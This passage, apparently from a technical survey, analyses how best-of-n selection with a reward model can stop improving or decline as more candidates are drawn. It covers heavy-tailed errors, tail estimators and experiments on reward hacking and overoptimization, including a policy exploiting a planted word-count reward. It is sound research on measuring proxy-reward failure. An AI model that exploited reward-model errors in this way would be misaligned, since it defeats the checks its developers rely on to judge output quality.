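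The return to μ can still hold on average across prompts. Suppose each prompt has 100,000 equally likely answers, each with an equal chance of being right or wrong and a fixed error drawn from the Student-t distribution above. While n is small compared with 100,000, the candidates are nearly all different, and the average result over many such prompts matches the earlier formulas. As n grows further, the same answer to a given prompt scores highest every time. About 52% of prompts then always get a correct answer and the rest always get a wrong one, so the average has almost returned to 50%. Drawing a new batch would not help a prompt whose top-scoring answer is wrong.

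Averaging over prompts gives μ only if the top scorers' errors are unrelated to quality across prompts. A real reward model may make the same error on many prompts. If it overrates a confident tone everywhere, and confident answers are worse than average, the top scorers will be worse than average on most prompts. One could instead average over many reward models trained on different data, but errors from shared annotators or a shared base model would remain.

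How large n must be before the finite number of possible outputs matters depends on their length. If a language model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.7, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³¹ and will not be drawn twice in any realistic number of samples. For one-word answers, a few dozen samples may already include every important output.

The effect also appears in experiments that reuse stored answers. Yano and colleagues drew up to 8,192 candidates at a time from pools of 10,000 answers per problem. A draw of 8,192 includes the pool's top-scoring answer more than half the time, even if the same answer can be drawn twice. Results for the largest draws therefore depend mostly on one answer per problem and are informative only when averaged over many problems.

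Some scorers, such as human judges or a prompted language model that samples its verdict, produce new errors on each use. A developer can measure this random part of the error by scoring the same output several times, and reduce it by averaging the scores, but the fixed part remains unchanged.

### Scores pooled over prompts

Researchers often pool scores from many prompts, which can create a heavy tail that no single prompt has. Suppose scores are normal with mean zero on every prompt, with a standard deviation of 1 on 99% of prompts and 10 on the rest. In the pooled data, a score above 10 occurs about once in 630 draws, and nearly all such scores come from the 1% of prompts with the larger standard deviation. Under a single normal distribution with the same mean and variance, a score above 10 would occur about once in 1.5 trillion draws.

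If the spread varies more smoothly across prompts, the pooled distribution can have a power-law tail. Suppose the error on each prompt is normal with variance 3/C, where C is the sum of three squared standard normal draws, made once for that prompt. The pooled errors then follow exactly a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. This does not require extreme spreads. Half of the prompts have a standard deviation below 1.13, and only one in ten has one above 2.27.

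The two descriptions give opposite predictions for best-of-n. Suppose again that answers are either right or wrong, with half of them correct on every prompt. Selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and within each prompt the error is normal and independent of correctness. More candidates therefore help on every prompt, and average accuracy with 1,000 candidates is about 93%. Applying the pooled error distribution to each prompt would instead predict that accuracy peaks at 73% with 11 candidates and falls to 58% with 1,000.

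In practice, tail shape often differs between prompts. Hsu and colleagues used the Hill estimator, a standard measure of tail weight, to estimate it separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses to each. The estimates ranged from light to heavy by their definition.

Ranks within a prompt can be pooled safely across prompts. Gui and colleagues show that applying the quantile identity to the average of the prompts' calibration curves gives exactly the average best-of-n result. But the average curve may have several peaks if quality peaks at a low quantile on easy prompts and at a high quantile on hard ones. Accuracy could then fall and rise again as n increases, so the rule of stopping at the first decline would no longer be reliable for the average.

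### Independent draws, duplicates and guided search

Ordinary repeated sampling satisfies the independence assumption. When the prompt and sampling settings are fixed, each output is a separate draw from the same distribution, even if the outputs look similar.

Duplicates do not violate independence, but they reduce the number of different candidates. Suppose ten common replies have a probability of 5% each and the other half of the probability is spread over replies that almost never repeat. A hundred draws then contain about 60 different replies. Formulas for the maximum of 100 values from a continuous distribution will overstate how high a score these draws reach. Removing the duplicates saves scoring time and does not change the winner. Drawing until there are 100 different replies takes about 180 draws, so it is about the same as best-of-180.

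The number of candidates may be random, as long as it does not depend on the scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a version in which this number follows a Poisson distribution. If there is one candidate plus a Poisson number of others with mean m, the winner's quantile has density (1 + m · u) · e^(m(u−1)), which replaces n · u^(n−1) in the quantile identity.

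If a user keeps sampling until an output scores at least t and returns that output, its expected quality is E[V | S ≥ t], the quantity in Theorem 5. The theorem applies directly, but the formulas for a fixed n do not, because the number of samples depends on the scores.

Search that uses scores to decide what to generate breaks the assumption altogether. For example, a system might write an answer in ten stages, sampling ten continuations at each stage and keeping the one with the highest score. It computes 100 scores, the same number as best-of-100. But each stage can multiply the probability of a given continuation by up to 10, so the ten stages together can multiply the probability of a particular answer by up to 10¹⁰, compared with 100 for best-of-100. This kind of search could routinely find a fault that occurs once in a million outputs.

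Kwa and colleagues also used a method that repeatedly changes tokens in whatever direction raises the score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the language model's own outputs. The language model would produce that sequence with probability about 10⁻⁵⁸², so best-of-n would need on the order of 10⁵⁸² candidates to find it. Results about the tail of sampled scores are of little use for outputs like this one, which sampling could not reach in practice.

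### How quickly the limits become accurate

Even where an extreme-value limit exists, it may be inaccurate at the values of n that people use. The maximum of normal draws, for example, approaches its Gumbel limit slowly. With the centre and spread that Yano and colleagues use, the Gumbel approximation compares with the true expected maximum as follows.

| Draws | Expected maximum | Gumbel approximation |
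|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.30 |

The limit is much more accurate for power laws. For a Pareto distribution at n = 100, its error in the probability that the maximum falls below any given level is at most 0.3 percentage points.

Small errors in approximating each maximum can become large errors in the estimated probability of a rare event. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers are both normal, and let r be the standard deviation for correct answers divided by that for wrong ones. If r is above 1, the highest-scoring answer is almost always correct once n is large enough. Yano and colleagues use the Gumbel approximation to estimate how fast the chance of a wrong winner shrinks, and find that it falls roughly like n^(−2(r−1)). In an appendix, they calculate the rate without the approximation and get n^(−(r²−1)). At r = 2, a tenfold increase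 in n reduces the chance of a wrong winner about 100-fold by the first formula and 1,000-fold by the second, apart from logarithmic factors.

With scores measured in standard deviations of the wrong answers, the highest correct answer scores about r · √(2 ln n). The chance that any given wrong answer outscores it is about e^(−r² ln n), which equals n^(−r²). There are roughly n wrong answers, so the direct rate, the chance that at least one of them outscores the best correct answer, is about n^(1−r²).

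The Gumbel approximation introduces error because it gives the highest score among the wrong answers an exponential tail. This is accurate near the centre of that maximum's distribution, but a normal tail falls faster and faster at the higher scores a wrong answer would need to beat the best correct one. The exponents from the Gumbel approximation and the normal tail differ by exactly (r − 1)², which is negligible at r = 1.1, where they are 0.20 and 0.21 respectively.

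The Gumbel approximation's error is already noticeable with moderate numbers of candidates. With r = 2, equal mean scores, and 50 correct and 50 wrong candidates, the approximation gives a 4.6% chance of a wrong winner, while direct calculation gives about 0.9%. With 500 of each, the figures are 0.07% and about 0.003%. The approximation overestimates the chance of a wrong winner in these cases, but both methods agree on which group wins as the number of candidates grows.

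Yano and colleagues prove that when the extreme-value approximation is used to estimate the probability that the winner is correct, its error is at most the sum of its errors for the two groups' maximum scores. For normal scores, those errors shrink more slowly than any power of n, so the bound cannot confirm a power-law rate. The approximation can still predict which group wins, but the rates it gives need a separate check.

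The paper reports that the approximation is off by about 3 to 4% on average at n = 32 for normal scores. For this reason, its stopping rule never stops before 32 candidates. In several of the examples above, the best n was between 5 and 11, so the rule would stop too late in those cases.

The approximation also needs many candidates in each group. If only 1% of answers are correct, a batch of 32 contains no correct answer 72% of the time, and those batches have no maximum among correct answers. The quantile identity avoids this problem because it is exact at every n.

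### Evidence that a result would transfer

Labelled outputs can be used to test whether Theorem 5 describes a reward model. If it does, then on some scale, good and bad outputs for the same prompt should have the same error distribution, with a heavy upper tail. As the cut-off rises, the average quality of the top-ranked outputs should also fall toward the mean quality for that prompt without dropping below it. If the average falls clearly below that mean, error is not independent of quality and the theorem does not apply, however heavy the measured tail is.

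One useful check is to replace each score with its rank within the prompt and repeat the analysis. If a conclusion about best-of-n changes, it depended on the score scale or on pooling prompts. A second check is to estimate the score distributions on one set of prompts, predict the selected response's quality at several values of n, and compare the predictions with results on new prompts. The candidates should come from the procedure used in practice, because results for independent samples do not cover guided search.

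The number of labelled outputs per prompt limits how far into the tail of scores any such test can reach. Gui and colleagues' mathematics experiments include 256 answers to each of 500 problems, so about 1,280 answers fall in the top 1% of scores, enough to estimate their accuracy to within a few percentage points. But the highest of 256 answers is only in the top 0.4% for its problem, so these data cannot show what happens in the top 0.01%, which would decide a search with 10,000 candidates. Yano and colleagues' pools of 10,000 answers include one answer per problem in that range.

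## How heavy the tails of real reward-model errors are

Few researchers have measured the tails of real reward models' scores, and fewer have separated the error from the quality. Existing measurements mostly suggest light tails. They also suggest that scores often vary more among wrong answers than among correct ones, though much of the extra variation is at the low end, where it does no harm.

### Estimating tail weight

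The usual tool is the Hill estimator, which assumes a power-law tail and estimates its index. Sort the values from the highest down, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ …, and choose how many of the top values, k, to treat as the tail. The estimate is

H = (1/k) · [ln(x₁/x₍ₖ₊₁₎) + … + ln(xₖ/x₍ₖ₊₁₎)].

Under a power law with index α, the logarithm of the ratio between a tail value and the threshold averages 1/α. So H estimates 1/α, and a larger H means a heavier tail.

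Suppose the five highest scores are 8, 6, 5, 4.5 and 4, and k is 4. The ratios of the first four scores to the fifth are 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. Their logarithms average 0.36, which is H, and the estimated index is 1/H, or 2.8. The standard error of H is about H/√k, or 0.18 here, so any index from about 1.9 to 5.6 lies within one standard error. A larger k reduces this noise but brings in values from the middle of the distribution, where the power law may not hold. Researchers therefore plot H against k (a Hill plot) and look for a range of k where H stays level.

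The estimator returns a positive number even when the data have no power-law tail. For a large sample of standard normal draws, H is about 0.29 when k covers the top 10%, 0.13 for the top 1% and 0.08 for the top 0.1%. The first value alone would suggest an index of 3.4, and only the steady decline in H as k shrinks shows that the tail is light.

H also depends on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary for a reward model trained on comparisons. Adding 10 to every score in the example lowers H from 0.36 to 0.12 and raises the estimated index from 2.8 to 8.2.

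A quantile plot shows the sorted data against the values expected from a reference distribution, without assuming a power law. The points form a straight line if the two match, and bend upward at the top if the data have a heavier upper tail than the reference. The exponential distribution is a useful reference because it marks the boundary between light and heavy tails.

The log-survival plot described earlier shows the logarithm of the share of values above s. For the error, the plot's slope tends to −λ as s increases, where λ is the rate in Gui and colleagues' formula for the quality of the highest scorers. Suppose correct answers score g points higher than wrong ones on average, and at high scores the share of wrong answers above s falls 20-fold for every g points. If the error is independent of whether an answer is correct, the odds that a top scorer is correct approach 20 times the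 odds for a random answer. With a heavy tail, the plot flattens and the odds for a top scorer approach those for a random answer.

### Why the scores of wrong answers matter more

A heavy tail in the combined distribution of scores could come from a few exceptionally good outputs or from a few overrated ones. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, labels can separate the two. A wrong answer has quality 0, so its score is its error, and the upper tail of wrong answers' scores shows how often the reward model overrates a wrong answer by a given amount. Correct answers can hide this tail in the combined distribution because they usually make up most of the high scores.

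Gui and colleagues split the data for each of 65 combinations of task and reward model into two halves. They tested how well labelled and unlabelled measures computed on one half predicted whether limiting n would improve accuracy on the other. The measure based on the accuracy of the top-scoring answers, which needs labels, ranked a case that benefited above one that did not 98% of the time. The spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, did so 36% of the time (95% interval 13% to 59%), a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. These figures are imprecise because only nine of the 130 cases benefited, but the difference between the two measures is large.

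### The first measurements

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models that did reasonably well on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. These were a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model based on the language model Pythia, and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They name Llama 7B-chat as the second scorer in the text, but label the plots Starling. They also had Llama 7B-chat generate 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting with five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

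The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal. Starling's were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier on the exponential quantile plot could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill plot settled near 0.20 for larger k but fluctuated for smaller k. Under a power law, 0.20 would mean an index of 5, but standard normal draws give the same value when k covers the top 4%.

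Starling's scores on the generated text looked light-tailed in every plot. Their distribution was close to normal with a longer lower tail, the exponential quantile plot bent downward, and the Hill plot never levelled off. Kwa and colleagues give this result more weight because generated text is closer to what a reward model scores in practice.

Sampling rarely produces scores in the far tail, so they also ran the token-changing search described earlier, for 1,000 iterations. A language model that produced the search's best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the original model, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Best-of-n has the same divergence with about 1.7 million candidates, and the highest of that many draws from a normal distribution is typically about 5 standard deviations above the mean. The search therefore found nothing like the enormous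 scores, reachable with little KL divergence, that make a KL penalty fail.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that the scores are consistent with light tails, but they caution that light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed error. The score S is the sum of quality V and error X, so a huge positive error could stay hidden if it always came with hugely negative quality. They consider this unlikely, and it cannot happen when quality has a lower limit. If V is never below 0, for example, X is never larger than S, so the error's upper tail cannot be heavier than the score's. On right-or-wrong tasks, where quality has such a limit, a light upper tail in the scores therefore implies a light upper tail in the error.

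Their other reservations are more serious. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and future reward models may have heavier tails, since heavy-tailed distributions are common elsewhere. The generated sequences also began with random tokens instead of a user's request, so they provide little evidence about answers to any particular prompt.

Within those limits, 16,000 scores are enough to rule out many heavy-tailed distributions. In a sample of that size from a normal distribution, an average of one score lies more than 3.84 standard deviations above the mean. For a Student-t distribution with the same standard deviation, the average is about 13 scores with 10 degrees of freedom and about 3 with 30. The sample could therefore reveal the tail with 10 degrees of freedom, which would make quality peak near 200 candidates. It could easily miss the tail with 30, which matters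 only at hundreds of thousands of candidates.

### Correct and wrong answers in newer reward models

Yano and colleagues scored a much larger set of labelled answers: 10,000 for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. They used six reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench 2. The table gives their figures for grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). The tail ratio is the length of the upper tail divided by that of the lower tail, so a value below 1 means that the lower tail is longer. Each cell gives the figure for correct answers, then for wrong ones.

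| Problems and language model | Reward model | Mean score | Variance | Tail ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | RAMO | −2.8 / −4 | 0.49 / 1.4 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| | Allen AI RB2 | 0.42 / −0.86 | 0.37 / 1.3 | 0.64 / 0.57 |
| | Skywork Llama 8B | 11 / 5.7 | 22 / 28 | 1.4 / 0.89 |
| | Skywork Qwen 1.7B | 4.2 / 1.1 | 1.9 / 5.3 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| | Skywork Qwen 4B | 11 / 7.8 | 1.9 / 6.3 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
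| | Skywork Qwen 8B | 6.4 / 2.5 | 2.2 / 7.5 | 0.72 / 0.71 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | RAMO | −2.1 / −3.2 | 2 / 4.3 | 0.75 / 0.65 |
| | Allen AI RB2 | −0.07 / −1 | 0.87 / 1.8 | 0.69 / 0.68 |
| | Skywork Llama 8B | 18 / 11 | 53 / 74 | 1.3 / 1.3 |
| | Skywork Qwen 1.7B | 6.1 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 8.1 | 0.64 / 0.68 |
| | Skywork Qwen 4B | 17 / 11 | 35 / 22 | 1.6 / 1.1 |
| | Skywork Qwen 8B | 8.3 / 4.7 | 7.1 / 12 | 0.70 / 0.66 |
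| MATH, Pythia-12B | RAMO | −5.4 / −7.3 | 3.7 / 6.9 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| | Allen AI RB2 | −3.8 / −5.3 | 2.3 / 2.5 | 1.1 / 1.3 |
| | Skywork Llama 8B | 0.29 / −6.1 | 42 / 48 | 0.88 / 0.98 |
| | Skywork Qwen 1.7B | −0.93 / −4.2 | 9.6 / 11 | 0.91 / 1.2 |
| | Skywork Qwen 4B | 5.3 / 1.2 | 17 / 15 | 0.97 / 1.3 |
| | Skywork Qwen 8B | −0.78 / −5.2 | 19 / 20 | 0.88 / 1.3 |

Correct answers have the higher mean in all 18 rows, and wrong answers have the larger variance in 16. The pattern also appears within single problems, where pooling across problems can't widen either group. Yano and colleagues found that correct answers had the higher mean in 89% of the problem instances they counted, and both the higher mean and the smaller variance in 71%. If scores were normal, accuracy in that 71% would rise and eventually fall as n grows.

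Yano and colleagues take this as evidence that such falls are frequent in practice. But variance measures spread in both directions, and only the upper side affects best-of-n. In 12 of the 16 rows where wrong answers have the larger variance, their lower tail is longer than their upper tail. Much of their extra spread therefore comes from wrong answers that the reward model correctly rates very low.

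For the Skywork Qwen 8B reward model on GSM8K, the normal formula gives an n* of about 125 candidates as the point where wrong answers catch up. The tail ratio for wrong answers is 0.71, so they could well catch up later. For Pythia-12B's answers, the formula could err in the opposite direction. The same reward model's variances for correct and wrong answers are nearly equal there, so the formula gives an n* far beyond any possible sample size. But the upper tail is longer than the lower tail for wrong answers and shorter for correct answers, so wrong answers could catch up much sooner than the variances imply.

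### Which distributions fit

Yano and colleagues also fitted nine standard distributions to the scores of Pythia-12B's answers on MATH. They checked each fit with the Anderson-Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails. The table shows how often six of the distributions passed for two of the reward models.

| Fitted distribution | Qwen 1.7B, correct | Qwen 1.7B, wrong | Qwen 8B, correct | Qwen 8B, wrong |
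|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45% | 23% | 41% | 9% |
| Student-t | 44% | 27% | 42% | 9% |
| Skew-normal | 65% | 43% | 56% | 41% |
| Skewed Student-t | 56% | 35% | 50% | 34% |
| Generalised normal | 60% | 45% | 62% | 28% |
| Laplace | 23% | 0% | 22% | 2% |

The Student-t distribution, which allows heavy tails on both sides, fits barely better than the normal. Allowing the two sides to differ improves the fit much more, so the scores seem to depart from normality mainly by being skewed. This is mild evidence against heavy tails and a reason to distrust formulas that assume normal scores.

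The paper concludes that standard distributions describe the scores reasonably well, but for wrong answers, none of the six distributions passed the test of fit even half of the time. The reported likelihoods imply that each fit used only about 300 wrong answers. A test on 300 answers mostly checks the middle of the distribution and gives almost no information about the top one in 1,000.

### Tail estimates for single prompts

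Hsu and colleagues estimated a tail separately for each prompt. They divided each score by an assumed maximum to get S, then applied the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − S). So a heavy tail in their sense means that many scores are close to the maximum, not that the error follows a power law.

The 500 prompts mentioned earlier come from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. A reward model with 3 billion parameters scored the responses. With k set to 32, the square root of the 1,024 responses per prompt, each estimate has a standard error of about 18% of its value, which would not explain why the estimates varied so widely.

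The paper gives a few example combinations of language model, task and reward model, but no table of estimates. Gemma-2-2B's answers to GSM8K were mostly heavy-tailed, by the paper's definition, when scored by a Gemma-based reward model. Llama-3-3B's answers to multiple-choice questions in college mathematics and chemistry were light-tailed when scored by a Llama-based reward model.

These labels are relative. Most of the experiments split the prompts at the median estimate, so half fall on the heavy side by construction. The estimates also depend on the assumed maximum. For the five scores in the earlier example, the estimate is 0.44 if the maximum is 10 and 0.13 if it is 20. The study is good evidence that the shape of the score distribution differs between prompts, but it does not show how often reward models make very large errors.

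### What a sample can miss

Even a large sample with a light tail can miss a rare source of very large errors, such as an unusual format that the reward model scores incorrectly. Such a source can still determine the limit, by the mixture result of Gui and colleagues.

The table uses the example in which half of all answers are correct. It compares purely normal error with a mixture in which the error is standard normal for 999 outputs in 1,000 and Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom for the remaining one.

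| Score | Outputs that score higher, under the mixture | Correct, purely normal error | Correct, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 83 | 92% | 92% |
| 4 | 1 in 1,400 | 97% | 97% |
| 5 | 1 in 37,000 | 99% | 96% |
| 6 | 1 in 160,000 | 99.6% | 72% |
| 7 | 1 in 260,000 | 99.8% | 64% |

The two cases are practically the same up to a score of 4. Beyond 5, normal errors are so scarce that most of the highest scores come from the rare group, and a high score is no longer good evidence of quality. The winner among 1,000 candidates scores above 5 less than 3% of the time, but the winner among a million nearly always scores above 6, where its chance of being correct is at most 72%.

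A study of 16,000 outputs would probably find nothing wrong, because it would include only about 16 outputs from the rare group. In 88% of such studies, none of those outputs would have an error above 5.

Such errors can have a very simple source. Kwa and colleagues deliberately added a heavy-tailed error to a reward model's score, based on how often the word "the" appeared. They treated the original score as true quality and trained a small language model on the sum. Midway through training, the model still wrote reasonable text but used "the" more than usual. Later it repeated the word constantly, and its scores passed a billion. Best-of-n could select such text only if the original model produced it, but the example shows that an error can be harmless on ordinary text and enormous elsewhere.

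Gui and colleagues proved that results up to a given n cannot rule out a fall in the winner's quality at larger n, so measuring that quality directly does not avoid the problem.

### The data that would settle it

The relevant evidence for a search over n candidates is the quality of outputs that score in roughly the top 1/n for their prompt. Collecting this evidence takes many samples per prompt but not necessarily many labels. Without fitting a distribution, a developer could score 10,000 outputs for each prompt, then label the top 10 and another 10 chosen at random. The random outputs give an estimate of μ, and the top ones show whether quality in the top thousandth is above or below μ.

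Much of this data already exists for mathematics and code. Yano and colleagues scored answers for 2,878 problem-model pairs, and every answer has a correctness label. The top thousandth for each pair contains 10 answers, which makes nearly 29,000 in all. Plotting accuracy against rank among these answers would show whether the calibration curve turns down in this range. Comparing the scores of the correct and wrong ones would help show whether a downturn comes from a heavy tail that both share or from larger errors on wrong answers.

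Detecting rare mis-scoring requires checking many prompts, since one kind of prompt may cause most of it. If 300 top-scoring outputs from 300 randomly chosen prompts include no gross mis-scoring, the true rate among such outputs is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to similar prompts and to the part of the score range the outputs came from, so checking a search over a million candidates would require drawing the top-scoring outputs from far larger pools.

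## Whether quality falls in practice as more candidates are drawn

In early experiments with best-of-n, quality rose with the number of candidates and then fell. In most later experiments with stronger reward models, quality kept rising or levelled off, and the clearest exceptions are in code generation. In several of those exceptions, the selected output was worse than one picked at random. Heavy-tailed error cannot cause this if it is independent of quality.

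### The early measurements

The first well-known case of quality falling came from grade-school mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained reward models to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. The training data were 100 sampled solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, each labelled by whether its final answer was correct. With a 6-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per test problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a large enough sample eventually includes wrong solutions that the reward model scores highly. They used 100 solutions in most of their experiments because this gave most of the gain with modest computation.

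Human labels are too expensive for tracing such a curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated the score from this "gold" model as the true quality V. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected responses with the smaller models and recorded the gold scores.

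For best-of-n, the gain in gold score over random selection followed the curve

gain = d · (α − β · d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence.

They chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on a run with up to 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well. The constants α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. More training data gave higher gold scores and smaller falls, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Switching to a larger language model reduced the gain from selection but barely changed where the gold score peaked.

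The term α · d resembles the normal benchmark, in which the gain grows roughly in proportion to d. The β term measures how far the results depart from that benchmark. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. A curve that peaked at 100 candidates would therefore fall back to the level of random selection only at about 5 million. With still more candidates, the formula puts the winner below random selection, which would rule out independent error. A run of 60,000 candidates is long enough to show the fall to the level of random selection only if the peak comes at about 32 candidates or fewer.

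Expected quality must rise with the score if quality is normally distributed and the error is independent of it and either normal or confined to a narrow range. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that the fall came from an error with some other distribution or from something besides independent noise. The later theorem by Gui and colleagues rules out every independent error whose log density is concave, but leaves both heavy tails and dependence as possible causes.

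The gold model is also a learned model with its own errors. Strictly, the experiment shows that the scores of two reward models diverge as selection gets stronger, and people might have judged some of the selected responses differently from the gold model.

### Larger searches since then

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment on a larger scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models they trained had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest average gold score across values of n.

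The height of this peak closely followed a + b · √(ln M), with constants a and b. This growth is very slow, since raising M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(ln M) by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation between peaks and a + b · ln M explained 99.0%, so that model's results hardly distinguish the two. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger models. The pattern also held with noisy training labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's.

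Their theoretical explanation does not use heavy tails. In it, quality is normally distributed, and M comparisons give information about only a limited number of responses. The useful KL divergence is then at most about ln(pM), where p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − 1, the number of candidates worth drawing grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

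This explains why the gain is limited, but not why quality would fall. The reward model in the proof scores each response at its expected quality given the comparisons, so a higher score always means higher expected quality, and drawing more candidates cannot lower it. Quality can fall only if the reward model ranks the highest-scoring responses incorrectly.

Yano and colleagues measured accuracy directly, using their 10,000 labelled answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems cover mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy over all pairs, then the accuracy over a subset in which they say reward hacking occurs.

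| Candidates | Skywork Qwen 1.7B | Skywork Qwen 4B | Skywork Qwen 8B | Allen AI RB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32.6% / 15.8% | 33.1% / 25.2% | 33.5% / 15.7% | 31.5% / 19.0% |
| 128 | 34.3% / 16.1% | 34.7% / 25.7% | 35.4% / 16.0% | 32.5% / 18.6% |
| 512 | 35.5% / 15.8% | 36.1% / 26.1% | 37.3% / 16.1% | 33.4% / 17.4% |
| 2,048 | 36.6% / 13.3% | 37.1% / 25.0% | 38.7% / 14.2% | 34.0% / 14.7% |
| 8,192 | 37.3% / 3.7% | 37.5% / 17.9% | 39.5% / 4.9% | 34.3% / 5.7% |

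Overall accuracy rose with every doubling of n for all four reward models, but drawing 256 times as many candidates added only 2.8 to 6.0 percentage points. A perfect selector, which returns a correct answer whenever the batch contains one, improves much faster. On a problem that the language model solves 1% of the time, a perfect selector succeeds 28% of the time with 32 candidates and almost always with 8,192. Yano and colleagues found that the gap between real and perfect selection often widened as n grew. Accuracy levelled off or declined for some combinations of task and reward model, and declines were particularly common with RAMO.

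The steep falls in the subset are weaker evidence than they look. Yano and colleagues do not define the subset, and if they picked problems because accuracy fell on them, the average was bound to fall. Accuracy at the largest draws also depends mostly on the top-scoring answers in each pool, so with almost any imperfect reward model it will end near zero on some problems and near 100% on others. The overall averages show that the gains from a larger search outweighed the losses up to 8,192 candidates.

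The same averages qualify the paper's conclusion that reward hacking is frequent. In 71% of problem instances, the means and variances of the scores implied that accuracy would eventually fall, assuming the scores were normally distributed. But overall accuracy was still rising at 8,192 candidates, so most of those falls probably had not happened by then.

### Mathematics under controlled conditions

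Gui and colleagues ran a smaller but more tightly controlled study. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, generated 256 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 and the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. Four open reward models then scored the same answers, so any difference between two curves must come from the scores. The table shows the results when the reward models received both the question and the answer.

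| Reward model | MATH-500: best n | Fall by n = 256 | GSM8K: best n | Fall by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1B | 24 | 0.5 points | 12 | 0.7 points |
| Skywork 3B | 160 | 0.1 points | 12 | 0.5 points |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 256 | none | 24 | 0.3 points |
| Tulu-3 8B | 64 | 0.5 points | 16 | 0.3 points |

None of these falls is statistically distinguishable from zero. But seven of the eight curves peaked before n = 256, so they usually levelled off rather than rising steadily. A fall of 2 or 3 points could also have gone unnoticed on MATH-500. At n = 256 the batch is the entire pool, so the result there depends on a single answer to each problem.

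The study could have detected a strong effect from independent, heavy-tailed error. In the earlier right-or-wrong example with Student-t error and 3 degrees of freedom, accuracy peaks at 73% and falls to about 62% by 256 candidates, a drop that would have been obvious in any of the eight curves. Somewhat lighter tails are harder to exclude, because with 10 degrees of freedom the peak would come at around 200 candidates. The GSM8K results also don't contradict those of Cobbe and colleagues, whose curve turned down only after 400 candidates.

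Gui and colleagues also scored the answers without the questions. Seven of the eight resulting curves again showed no clear fall. The exception was Tulu on MATH-500, where accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and then dropped by 6.0 points. To find out why, they tried two more formats, one that replaced the question with the words "[Question omitted]" and one that paired each answer with the question from a different problem.

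| What Tulu saw (MATH-500) | Rank accuracy | Accuracy of top 1% minus mean | Best n | Fall by n = 256 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 70% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Another problem's question and answer | 61% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

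The answer-only format both removed the question and presented the answer as a message from the user instead of a reply from the assistant. Replacing the question with "[Question omitted]" restored the usual layout, and the clear fall disappeared. A missing question is therefore not enough to cause the fall, and the unfamiliar layout probably contributed. Even mismatched questions caused a smaller fall than the answer-only format. Skywork Qwen3-4B had no clear fall in any of the four formats, though with mismatched questions its accuracy peaked at 8 candidates and then dropped by 2.3 points (interval −0.3 to 4.8).

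Some of Tulu's answer-only loss may come from how the study marks answers, which is by comparing the final answer in a box with the correct one. The top 1% of answers in the failing format were shorter than the others and contained a box 2.6 percentage points less often, so some may have been marked wrong for a missing box rather than for their mathematics. Either way, the reward model favoured answers that the study marked wrong.

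### Code generation

Gui and colleagues ran a broader test on a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt, generated by four language models. The dataset covers competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), academic multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP+) and explicit formatting instructions (IFEval). Thirteen reward models scored the responses to all five tasks, giving 65 combinations of reward model and task.

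The tail excess for each combination is the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses minus the accuracy of all 32. It was positive in 59 of the 65 combinations. All six negative values were in code generation, where the top four responses were less accurate than the full set for nearly half of the reward models.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best n | Accuracy lost between best n and n = 32 |
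|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
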